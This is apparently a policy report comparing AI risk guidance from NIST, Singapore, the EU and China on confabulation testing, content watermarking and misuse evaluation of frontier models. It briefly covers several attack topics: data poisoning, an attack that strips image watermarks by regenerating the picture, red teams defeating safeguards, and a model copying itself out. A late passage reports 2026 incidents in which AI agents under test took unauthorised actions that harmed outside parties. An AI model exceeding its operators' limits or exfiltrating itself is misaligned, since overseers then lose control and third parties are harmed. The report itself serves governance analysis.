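4. Under Manage 3.2, it retrains or retires a model that performs outside its limits.

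NIST tagged 18 actions with confabulation: three under Govern, ten under Measure, five under Manage and none under Map. But two of the most useful actions, comparing outputs with facts known to be correct and using fact-checking techniques, are under Map. NIST tagged both only with information integrity, so a hospital that searched the profile for confabulation would miss them.

The suggested actions specify neither an error limit nor a sample size, so the hospital also has to choose both itself. Suppose it will tolerate one seriously false summary in 500. If its doctors check 100 summaries and find no such error, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, fifteen times the limit. They would need to check about 1,500 summaries without finding an error to be 95 per cent confident that the model meets the limit. Another hospital could tolerate one such error in 50, check a handful of summaries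 and claim to have followed the profile just as closely.

There is good reason to leave out the error limit, because how many false statements are tolerable depends on the use. NIST notes that invention can be desirable in images, audio and video. A medical regulator is better placed to set a limit for patient summaries than a standards agency that writes for every sector. The case for leaving out the method is weaker. Every hospital has to decide how many outputs to check, and NIST could have suggested a default without deciding how safe each product must be.

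### Two hundred and twelve suggestions

The profile lists 212 suggested actions across 49 subcategories and does not rank them by importance. About a third have the information integrity tag and only four have the environmental tag, but these proportions are a poor guide to the size of the risks. The public working group that advised NIST concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents, and most of the actions concern those topics.

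NIST could have marked a few priority actions for each role, since it already lists the roles relevant to most subcategories. This could help a clinic with one compliance officer decide what to do first. A single ranking for all organisations would suit neither a model developer nor a clinic because, as NIST warns, not every action applies to every organisation.

Some of the suggested techniques are also immature. To address confabulation, NIST recommends explanation methods such as gradient-based attribution, which estimates how strongly each part of the input influenced an output. This can help an engineer investigate a mistake, but it does not show whether a statement is true. NIST acknowledges in an appendix to the profile that current pre-deployment tests may be inadequate or poorly matched to real conditions, and that a good score on a professional exam designed for humans does not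 prove that a model is reliable in that profession. These sensible cautions would be more useful beside the recommended actions, where readers could see which actions depend on unproven methods.

Flexibility is useful when methods change quickly. A developer that finds a better way to detect invented citations can use it at once, whereas a mandatory test from 2024 might by now measure the wrong thing. An organisation can also adopt the parts that suit it without waiting for NIST to settle every scientific question. The drawback is that two companies can both say they follow the profile and mean very different things by it.

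The profile remains voluntary, and its future is uncertain. According to NIST's resource site, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the base framework. NIST (2026) still listed this among its tasks in slides from March. On its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page in June 2026, NIST said that a revision was under way and still linked to the July 2024 profile. The instruction covers only the base framework, but the profile uses the same structure and discusses all three subjects. If NIST extends the deletions to the profile, it will have to rewrite much of the material on information integrity, bias and environmental damage. The actions on confabulation could mostly remain, since a false patient summary is a problem regardless of one's views on misinformation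 policy.

### Secure development

In the same month as the profile, NIST published SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It addresses the narrower problem of stopping attackers from tampering with a model or stealing it during development. It adds AI-specific guidance to NIST's existing framework for secure software, which has four groups of practices: prepare the organisation, protect the software, produce well-secured software, and respond to vulnerabilities.

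The main addition is NIST's recommendation that developers check training data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it, track where it came from, and protect both the data and the model's parameters against unauthorised access or changes. Programmers can inspect the code that determines what ordinary software does, but a model's behaviour depends largely on its training data and parameters. An attacker who plants a few thousand misleading documents in the data may change that behaviour without touching any code.

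SP 800-218A is easier to use than the Generative AI Profile in one respect, because NIST gives each task a high, medium or low priority. It also distinguishes firm recommendations from points that a developer only needs to consider. However, its scope is narrower. It covers developing models and integrating them into other software, but not operating them after deployment, and it does not separate dual-use models from other generative ones. Protecting a model also does not prevent it from giving users false medical advice. Separate NIST guidance covers models that could help users with weapons or cyberattacks.

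### Singapore's nine dimensions

Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* in May 2024. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote it with the AI Verify Foundation, which the authority set up to promote AI testing. The framework has nine dimensions: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, research on safety and alignment, and AI for the public good.

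Singapore's framework covers several of the same subjects as NIST's guidance. NIST wrote mostly for organisations that manage their own risks, while Singapore also set out what governments and industry should build together, such as common safety tests and channels for reporting incidents. It proposed that developers disclose basic facts about a model's data, test results and known limits in a standard form, which it compared to a food label. These disclosures would help a hospital choose between two models, which developers' private risk registers cannot do. The framework is shorter than NIST's tables and much less specific, so a company would need other guidance to put it into practice.

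Singapore has since supplied some of that guidance for testing. In 2025 it ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisers concluded that testers should first work out which risks matter in each setting, and should not expect to find suitable test data ready-made. The authority then consulted on a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The draft covered the risks of invented content, undesirable content, disclosure of sensitive data, and vulnerability to prompts designed to bypass safeguards.

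The starter kit is for testing the finished application, including its filters and data sources. This approach suits testing for confabulation, because a hospital's product may draw on verified records that the model alone lacks. However, it leaves each company to find for itself the faults common to applications built on the same model. Even with a standard test, a company must still decide what score is good enough, which depends on the harm an error would do.

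### The EU's duty to mark content

The EU went beyond advice on labelling AI-generated content. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The European Commission explains that deployers must disclose deepfakes to their audience, meaning images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

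These duties apply to systems whatever the size of their models, so the provider of a voice-cloning app has the same marking duty as the provider of ChatGPT. The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition until 2 December for marking output from systems already on the market. The Commission explained their scope in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

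Article 50 requires solutions that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible, but does not prescribe a technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, sets out one way to meet these requirements. Because no single technique currently meets all four for images, audio, video and text in document files, signatories must generally use at least two layers.

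The first layer is digitally signed metadata, which is information stored in a file alongside its content. The provider's software records that AI produced the picture, computes a short code from the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check whether the record has changed. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, the only technology that meets the Code's criteria is C2PA, an industry standard for recording the origin of media. But metadata is easy to lose, for example when someone takes a screenshot of the picture.

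The second layer is a watermark made of small changes to the content that people do not notice but a detector can find. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only this layer, and very short text needs neither layer. The Code sets the cutoff for very short text at 200 tokens, about 150 English words.

Signatories must also provide a detector, normally free of charge. Services with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if the detector is expensive to run, but they may not charge authorities, journalists, researchers or civil society organisations. Without interoperability, a journalist checking an unfamiliar picture would have to try one company's detector after another. The final Code therefore requires signatories to make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027, according to the law firm Freshfields' blog post *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).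 They can use a common access method, a readable signpost in the content that points to the right detector, a shared detector, or something comparable.

The Code provides three optional EU icons for deployers. In tests in several member states, users noticed and understood the icons more easily when they included an explicit word such as "modified". An earlier draft had a common scheme for distinguishing fully AI-generated content from AI-assisted content, but the experts dropped it. A publisher that relies on the exemption for human review must identify who holds editorial responsibility and document how review works, but need not document each review. This spares newsrooms a lot of paperwork, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether an editor checked an article or only approved it.

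### Why short text is hard to watermark

The Code does not prescribe a method for text, but a simple one from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) shows where the difficulty lies. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" and a "red" list. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. A detector with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If the lists are equally long, about half the tokens in unmarked text will be green by chance. The detector calculates

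z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

where G is the number of green tokens and T is the total. The higher z is, the less likely it is that chance explains the result. The table assumes that the watermark raises the green share to 65 per cent and that an editor then replaces half the tokens with others that are green only half the time.

| Text | Tokens | Green share | z | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
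|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 50 | 65% | 2.1 | About 1 in 60 |
| Unedited | 200 | 65% | 4.2 | About 1 in 90,000 |
| Half replaced | 200 | 57.5% | 2.1 | About 1 in 60 |
| Half replaced | 800 | 57.5% | 4.2 | About 1 in 90,000 |

An exemption for very short text therefore makes sense. If a school tested 6,000 honest 50-token answers and treated a z of 2.1 as proof of AI use, it would accuse about 100 pupils. Editing also makes detection harder. After half the tokens have changed, the detector needs four times as much text. Real edits can weaken the watermark more than the table suggests, because replacing one token also changes the lists for the next. Text with only one natural wording, such as a quotation or a line of computer code, is hard to watermark because there are few alternative tokens to choose from.

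The experts who drafted the Code required text watermarks even though they knew these were less reliable. They allowed signatories to restrict the detector to verified experts, including authorities, journalists, researchers and educational organisations. This restriction prevents some false accusations by the public, but a school can qualify as an expert user and still misread a result. The drafters judged forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in unmarked content, too immature to meet the legal requirements, so they made it optional.

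### What survives editing

Experiments support the concern about edited text, but they also show that a watermark can survive substantial rewriting. For a second paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked people to paraphrase watermarked text. The detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise the watermark after paraphrasing, when set to raise a false alarm once in 100,000 cases. Many newspaper articles would be long enough for this, but most social media posts would be too short.

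Image watermarks withstand many ordinary changes, such as compression, but are more vulnerable to deliberate removal. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that adds random noise to a picture, then uses a generative model to reconstruct a clean version. The attack removed between 93 and 99 per cent of the watermarks made with one relatively resistant method, while conventional distortions removed no more than 3 per cent. The experiment used older methods, and watermarks that alter an image's overall structure may be harder to remove, but it is still good evidence that a watermark able to survive accidental damage may not survive a deliberate attack.

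A provider can therefore get very different results depending on which edits it includes in its tests. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the Code lets signatories show compliance through their own documented tests, which the authorities may review. NIST's thresholds have the same problem, but it is harder to justify here. A hospital and a novelist can tolerate different amounts of falsehood, but a photograph goes through much the same cropping and compression whoever made it, so a common test is feasible. The better argument for waiting is that a benchmark fixed too early could favour today's techniques and give attackers a target. The Code leaves room for progress by letting a provider replace the two layers with a single technique if it can prove that the technique works at least as well.

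Marking also does little about people who run a model on their own computers, because they can often switch off a watermark that a separate program adds. For open-source systems, the Code requires only that the documentation alert users to the practice of leaving metadata marks in place. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, commented on the second draft and asked for stronger provisions on models with downloadable parameters. It also asked for more privacy protection, since the metadata that proves where a picture came from might reveal something about its maker. The final text encourages signatories to leave privacy-sensitive information out of any richer metadata they choose to add.

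A positive result from a detector is more informative than a negative one. If a reliable detector finds a mark, AI very probably produced or altered the content. If it finds nothing, the content may be a genuine photograph, the output of a model that adds no mark, or a fake from which somebody removed the mark.

### Who applies the marks

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the providers. Midjourney, xAI and the voice company ElevenLabs were not on the list. They have the same legal duties if they offer their systems in the EU, but must show the authorities individually that their measures are adequate.

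Signatures indicate what companies intend to do, but there is less evidence of what they actually do. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content and Implications under the EU AI Act* (Rijsbosch et al., 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38 per cent. The study came before the marking duty applied, so the figure is a baseline for judging the law rather than evidence that it has failed. Repeating the study in 2027 would give much better evidence of the law's effect.

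Marking AI-generated content does not help viewers if nobody reads the mark. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight large social platforms. Only YouTube gave users any indication of the video's origin, and it did so in the description. The test used only one video, and platforms may have improved since. But the result shows a gap in the EU's approach, because the Code only encourages signatories that operate platforms to preserve metadata.

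### China's duties for platforms

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, also cover platforms. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with three other government bodies, and a mandatory national standard supplies the technical details. Providers must add visible or audible labels to several kinds of content that could confuse the public, such as realistic faces, cloned voices and text that imitates a person's writing. They must also put a hidden label identifying the provider and the item in the file's metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them.

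Platforms then have to check what users upload. If the metadata contains a label, the platform must tell the audience that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the user declares that AI was involved, the platform must describe the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither but the platform detects traces of AI, it must describe the content as suspected of being AI-generated. The rules prohibit maliciously removing, altering or forging labels. A user may ask the provider for a copy without a visible label, but has to accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

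This covers the step between marking content and showing the mark to somebody, which European law leaves largely to deployers and to voluntary action by platforms. It also involves more monitoring of what people publish, and the records can link a user to a particular piece of content. The third category is the least reliable, because it depends on the kind of forensic detection that the EU's experts considered immature. Platforms that label too little will miss many fakes whose marks have been removed, but labelling too much will cast doubt on genuine photographs.

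## What guidance for dual-use foundation models asks

Guidance on dual-use foundation models is mainly for developers, whereas guidance on generative AI helps organizations such as hospitals and publishers manage their own use of a model. Developers have to work out how somebody might use a model to cause serious harm, test whether the model would help them do it, and decide whether and how to release it. The two most detailed texts are AI 800-1, a draft from NIST, and the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. They describe similar steps, but the EU chapter requires developers to make commitments earlier and report more. Neither text sets the level of risk at which a developer has to stop.

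### NIST's seven objectives

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second draft of AI 800-1. The US AI Safety Institute wrote it. That NIST centre has since changed its name twice and is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The draft concerns deliberate misuse, such as using models to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to make sexual images of children or of real people who have not consented. It does not cover accidents and has little on models that escape human control by themselves, although the 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model, which NIST adopted, mentions evading human control.

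NIST sets seven objectives and suggests practices for each, twenty in all. It also recommends ways to carry out the practices and gives examples of records to keep.

1. Identify potential misuse. Before training, the developer forecasts the model's abilities, chiefly from evidence about similar models already in use. It then writes threat profiles, each of which names an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks where the model could help, and the harm that would follow. For each profile it estimates the likelihood and size of the harm.
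2. Plan to manage the risk. The developer matches each ability it expects to suitable safeguards and sets aside the time and resources to build and test them.
3. Protect the model from theft, if theft would add to the risk. A developer that relies on keeping its model secret should go ahead only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt development if that risk rises.
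4. Measure the risk. The developer tests the model's abilities during and after training, and a red team tries to get past its safeguards.
5. Reduce the risk before release. The developer adds safeguards in proportion to the risk, estimates what risk remains, and considers changing or delaying the release if it cannot manage that risk.
6. Monitor and respond. After release the developer watches for misuse, prepares for incidents, rewards outsiders who report flaws, and promises not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith.
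7. Disclose. The developer publishes regular reports on its tests and safeguards, tells firms that build on the model what precautions to take, and shares verified reports of misuse.

The most practical advice is that developers can start with cheap automated tests, since realistic ones are expensive, and move on to better tests if the results suggest danger or are inconclusive. This works when the cheap test is easier than a real attack, because a model that fails the easier task will probably fail the harder one too. For the same reason, NIST says that red teams' practice tasks should be no harder than a real attack.

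Testers should also get the best performance they can out of the model by adjusting prompts, fine-tuning it or connecting it to software tools. If a criminal group could spend a year on an attack and the red team has only two weeks, the developer can compensate by splitting the task into parts or giving the team fuller access to the model. Otherwise, a reassuring result may only mean that the testers had too little time.

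### Putting a number on the added risk

An appendix on cyberattacks explains how a developer might calculate marginal risk. The developer first estimates the harm that one kind of attack already causes, then works out how much the model could multiply it. A model can save attackers time so that each attempts more attacks, raise the share of attacks that succeed, or enable more people to attack.

In NIST's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20 per cent of the time an attacker spends on an operation. Each operation then takes 80 per cent as long, so the attacker can make 1.25 times as many attempts (1/0.8). If nothing else changes, harm rises by a quarter.

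A developer can combine several effects in the same way. Suppose a type of ransomware attack costs hospitals $400 million a year, and the same model also raises the success rate from 10 to 12 per cent, a factor of 1.2. Multiplying the factors gives 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5, so the model would add $200 million a year to hospitals' costs.

The calculation becomes more sensitive to measurement errors as models improve. A model that automates 80 per cent of an operation multiplies attempts by five, and one that automates 90 per cent multiplies them by ten, so a small error in measuring the automated share can double the result. NIST also warns that real effects are rarely this simple, because each additional target may be harder to break into and cheaper attacks may attract new criminals. For rare disasters, it suggests multiplying the harm by the increase in its probability, but that probability may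 have to be estimated from expert opinion or a few past cases.

NIST acknowledges these weaknesses and lists seven difficulties, including scarce expertise on weapons, tests that would be dangerous or unethical to make realistic, and safeguards that fail when somebody rewords a request. It accepts that developers may not be able to meet some of the objectives fully with current science. It therefore suggests a margin of safety in case the real risk is higher than the measured one, and recommends a larger margin for more severe or uncertain risks. But it gives no figure for the margin and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate.

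### The wider supply chain and the unfinished draft

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the notice that accompanied the second draft, lists more advice for those in the supply chain besides developers among the changes. A cloud company can protect the model parameters stored on its machines. A site that hosts models can ban harmful uses in its terms of service and look for violations. A firm that builds an application can start from the developer's risk information and add safeguards for its own setting. The draft also covers app stores, outside evaluators, academics, government agencies and the public. This advice is much shorter than the advice for developers and mostly directs readers to the relevant objectives. It doesn't specify who should act when several firms could prevent the same misuse.

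NIST released the second draft of AI 800-1 on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on which the draft partly relied. Comments were open until 15 March, but NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and its website still listed the text as a draft in March 2026. That month NIST published another report in the same series, on monitoring AI systems after release. In it, NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as incident monitoring. AI 800-1 remains a useful checklist, but it is still a draft, and following it is voluntary.

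### Three disputes over AI 800-1

NIST released the first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024 and received feedback from more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society. The comments raised disagreements about thresholds, context and open models that also matter for the EU's rules.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, compared thresholds based on capability with thresholds based on probability and harm. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as breaking into a test network. The other kind describes the expected damage, such as a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. This is closer to what the public cares about, and it takes account of defences, since an ability becomes less dangerous as hospitals improve their security. But the estimates are so uncertain that two competent teams might put the chance at one in 1,000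 and one in 100,000, and only the second team would approve the release.

Capability thresholds are clearer, though someone still has to explain why one ability is too dangerous and a slightly weaker one is not. A sensible combination is to use rough estimates of harm to set the capability threshold, then test each release against it. NIST's second draft prescribes neither kind of threshold. Developers instead estimate likelihood and impact and compare the result with their own risk tolerance.

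The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), together with the research institute Data & Society, raised the problem of risks that depend on context, as did the think tank ITIF. For example, a sexual image of an adult may be lawful or abusive depending on whether the person agreed to it, which cannot be determined from the request to an image model. In the second draft, NIST acknowledges that misuse depends on more than the model and recommends that developers consider attackers' motives and resources, physical barriers and society's defences. This should improve developers' estimates, but it requires them to judge matters they know little about, such as how quickly hospitals patch their software. NIST's proposal to share threat profiles would help if people who know the setting could correct the developer's assumptions.

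The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research bodies that promotes open AI development, addressed open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Much of the advice assumes that a developer can see and control how people use its model, but a developer that has published the parameters cannot block a user or withdraw a dangerous version. NIST revised the draft so that developers of open models could apply it in proportion to the risk. For example, NIST suggests offering a model through the developer's own servers before publishing the parameters, and working with hosting sites to deal with versions people have adapted for misuse.

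The emphasis on marginal risk also helps developers of open models, because a model that adds little risk beyond that of models people can already download needs few extra precautions. But nobody can recall a published model, so its developer needs a larger margin of safety and more thorough tests before release, even if the model looks no more dangerous than a closed one.

### The EU's safety framework

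The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers similar topics for models with systemic risk. Following it does not conclusively prove that a developer complies with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

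A signatory first writes a safety framework, its policy for managing systemic risks. The framework must set out risk levels, or tiers, that the signatory defines in advance, and the safeguards each tier would require. It must also explain when the signatory will run tests, who is responsible for which risks, and when the signatory expects its models to reach a higher tier. The signatory must approve the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that the model meets the condition for systemic risk. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

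AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that tiers make companies decide in advance which abilities would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of release. This helps because a company is more likely to find reasons to accept a risk when a launch is days away. But the company writes the tiers itself and may revise them. The Code makes revisions visible by requiring a dated record of what changed and why.

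Writing a framework has also become easier. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a free template based mainly on the Code, with example wording and sections for developers to complete. A template can save a small company a lot of work, but two companies using the same one may still set very different limits.

The table shows the main steps and the decisions that remain with the developer.

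| Step | What the Code requires | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Assess the four named risks, look for others and write scenarios | Which other risks are systemic, and how many scenarios to write |
| Define tiers | Base them on measurable capabilities, with at least one tier the model has not reached | Where each tier begins |
| Analyse risks | Run state-of-the-art tests and estimate probability and severity | Which tests to use, how often to run them, and whether to express the estimate in numbers |
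| Judge acceptability | Apply the criteria with a safety margin | How much risk is acceptable, and how large the margin is |
| Add safeguards | Make them robust enough against deliberate attempts to defeat them | Which safeguards to use, and how robust is enough |
| Secure the model | Protect it against outside groups, insiders and other expected attackers | Which stronger attackers to expect |
| Decide on release | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Whether to release, restrict, delay or withdraw the model |
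| Report and update | Explain the decision to the AI Office and revise it when its basis weakens | Whether new evidence is serious enough to require a revision |

### From scenario to test result

Suppose a company has used 3 × 10^25 operations to train Heron, a model that can write and run software. Cyber offence is one of the four risks the company must always assess, and the assessment starts with scenarios. In the main one, a criminal group with ordinary skills uses Heron to break into a water utility's office network, reach the systems that control its pumps and demand a ransom.

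The tests would differ if the company had imagined a lone beginner instead. A skilled group benefits from a model that saves time on difficult steps, while a beginner needs one that can carry out most of the attack. A company that considered only beginners might therefore overlook a model that makes existing criminals much more productive.

The framework has three tiers for cyber risk. A model reaches the first tier when it can help with individual steps, as the company's previous model could. It reaches the second when it can break into a simulated company network by itself in 20 per cent of attempts. The third requires the same success rate against a much better defended industrial network. The company had to make the tiers measurable, but it chose the 20 per cent figure itself. If it had chosen 5 or 50 per cent, the same test result could have led to a different decision.

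The company now gathers evidence that does not depend on Heron, such as records of past attacks and the abilities of rival models, and uses it to design the tests. It then runs Heron 30 times on the simulated company network, with refusals switched off and good software tools connected. Heron succeeds in two runs, about 7 per cent. With so few runs, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 20 per cent.

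If the company had run the test 10 times without a success, the result would have looked better but been weaker evidence, because the true success rate could still have been as high as 26 per cent. More runs need not be expensive. A successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on the UK institute's hardest range typically costs $168, and 30 runs at that price would cost about $5,000.

The company must also explore the model without a fixed test, because an attacker might find a method that the test designers did not expect. The company combines all the evidence into an estimate of probability and severity. The European Commission accepts percentages, sums of money and verbal ratings such as "moderate" or "critical". Using a verbal rating may be more honest when the evidence is poor, since a precise percentage would suggest knowledge that nobody has. But verbal ratings make it harder for the AI Office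 to compare companies or to discover later that an estimate was wrong.

### Outside evaluators

Heron's developer would normally need independent external evaluators to take part in the tests before release. The Code makes an exception if the model is similarly safe to one that has already qualified as safe, or if the developer cannot find a suitably qualified evaluator. The developer must justify relying on either exception to the AI Office. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions.

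In a survey that Uuk and colleagues published in December 2024, during the drafting of the Code, most experts expected independent audits before release to be effective. Actual audits may be less effective, because an evaluator with two weeks and limited access may miss the same dangerous ability that the developer's own staff missed.

The Code also requires a developer, after release, to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning where this exists. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. NIST also recommends legal protection for researchers, but only suggests that developers consider giving them versions with fewer safeguards. The Code's requirement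 is more useful for testing a model's abilities, because a researcher who sees only refusals cannot find out what Heron could do for an attacker who gets past them.

### Heron's safety margin

Heron's measured success rate of 7 per cent is well below the second tier, which starts at 20 per cent. But the European Commission requires a safety margin to allow for later improvements, tests that failed to reveal the model's full ability, and safeguards that attackers may defeat, so the company halves the threshold to 10 per cent.

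The company still has to choose which figure to compare with that lower threshold of 10 per cent. The measured rate is below it, but the upper limit, about 20 per cent, is above it. If the company uses the measured rate, it can release Heron with its ordinary safeguards. If it uses the upper limit, it must treat Heron as having reached the second tier. A company could argue that either choice leaves an "appropriate" margin, the word the Code uses, although the upper limit takes better account of the small sample. Heron's developer chooses the upper limit.

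### Safeguards and theft

The framework requires stronger safeguards at the second tier. The company adds a program that screens conversations for signs of an attack, gives vetted security firms fuller access than the public gets, and keeps the model's parameters private. A red team then gets past the screening in 1 of every 100 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once, so the company also needs to detect repeated attempts and suspend the accounts behind them. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust", but the Code does not specify an acceptable failure rate.

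The screening would not stop somebody who stole the model and ran it without the program. The company must therefore set a security goal that describes the attackers it intends to keep out. Under the glossary, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, these must include outside groups with skills comparable to those of about ten experienced professionals, several months to work, a budget of up to €1 million and substantial existing infrastructure for attacks. The goal must also cover insiders, including an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. The company has to plan for a foreign intelligence service only if it expects one to attack. This is one of the more consequential judgements in the procedure, because deciding not to expect such an attack would save the company a lot of money.

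The security duties do not apply if a more capable model is already available for download, and they end once a developer publishes its model's parameters. This is consistent with marginal risk, because stealing Heron would give criminals little if they could download something better. If the company wanted to publish Heron, however, it could no longer rely on its screening program or customer vetting. It would have to show that the risk was acceptable without them, perhaps by removing dangerous material from the training data.

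### The release decision

With the safeguards in place, the company repeats the identification, analysis and acceptance steps. It concludes that the remaining cyber risk is acceptable and releases Heron, giving only vetted firms the fullest access. If it had found the risk unacceptable, it would have had to restrict the release further, improve the safeguards or keep the model off the market. Before release, it must also find that Heron's other systemic risks, and all its systemic risks combined, are acceptable.

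The rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks is less strict than it sounds, because the developer judges acceptability by criteria it wrote itself. The chapter has no step at which the AI Office approves a model before release. The criteria still restrain the developer, because it must justify them and show how it applied them. If Heron had succeeded in 15 of 30 runs, the company could hardly have claimed the model was below a tier that started at 20 per cent.

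The Code also requires clear responsibilities. It presumes this requirement is met if a board committee or another suitable independent body oversees systemic risk, at least one senior manager who does not also run research or product development monitors it, and somebody else checks that the process works. The head of product may still take part in the decision, but a colleague who is not responsible for the launch can challenge it. Who makes the decision is probably as important as the wording of the tiers, because the procedure depends on judgement at so many points.

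### Reports and revisions

The company explains its decision in a model report, which the AI Office should normally receive by the time Heron goes on the market. The report describes how the company developed the model, how it expects people to use it, and why it considers the risks acceptable. It includes the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also compares the risk with and without safeguards, and lists the conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold. An outside expert could use this material to check the reasoning behind the decision. The company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

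The public sees much less. AI Frontiers reports that companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but the Code requires this only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers may leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards. A water company can learn from a summary that Heron has some ability to attack networks, but probably not whether the developer's choice of margin was reasonable.

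A developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. Suppose that four months after the release, researchers publish a tool that raises Heron's success rate from 7 to 30 per cent. Heron's developer would have to assess it again, even though the model has not changed. If the developer plans a change that undermines the justification, it must complete the new assessment before releasing that change. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's abilities have not changed. It must also review the framework every 12 months, or sooner if there are signs that the framework no longer works. Separate deadlines apply to serious incidents.

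Developers can use a shortcut for models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. This can save them from repeating work for a small or weaker version of a model that has already gone through the procedure. But the comparison is only as reliable as the original assessment. A model that was on the market before the chapter appeared can serve as a reference even if it never went through the full procedure, provided it meets the other conditions.

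The Code will also need revision as tests improve. In their 2025 statement, the experts who chaired the drafting asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. Until it is revised, developers can adapt because many duties refer to the "state of the art" instead of naming a test. This wording keeps developers from relying on obsolete tests, but it can lead to arguments about which new methods are good enough.

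### Incidents during training and testing

Some models cause harm before anyone decides whether to release them, as AI agents did in 2026 when they acted against real people and organisations during tests. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for such incidents. The practices cover five phases: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. According to the National Law Review (2026), they are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though deployers can also use them. They address a danger that AI 800-1 largely leaves out, which is that agents may breach an operator's limits by taking significant actions nobody instructed them to take. The practices are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov, but the lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them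 to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices offer little to the organisations agents harm. By his account, four leading developers disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but he is right that the practices are mainly for organisations running the agents. They do recommend telling affected organisations what happened and sharing records with them, which helps those organisations respond to an attack but not prepare for one.

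## The legal force of supplementary guidance

NIST's draft guidelines and the EU's Code of Practice both call for developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Ignoring NIST's draft breaks no law, but releasing a model with systemic risk in the EU without evaluating it breaks the AI Act, whether or not the developer signed the Code. The table lists the main forms of guidance from weakest to strongest legal force.

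| Form | Examples | Why a developer follows it | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice or a voluntary promise | NIST's AI 800-1, the White House accord of September 2026 | It agrees with the advice or wants to protect its reputation | No direct legal penalty |
| Guidance backed by procurement or a licence | Japan's guideline on government purchases of generative AI | It wants a contract or needs to keep a licence | It may lose the contract or the licence |
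| A code that helps to prove compliance | The EU's Code of Practice | The code is the easiest way to show that it meets a legal duty | It must show compliance in another way |
| A duty to publish and follow its own safety framework | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | The law requires a framework and holds the developer to it | It breaks the law |
| A direct statutory duty | South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 55 of the EU AI Act | The law states what it must do | It breaks the law |

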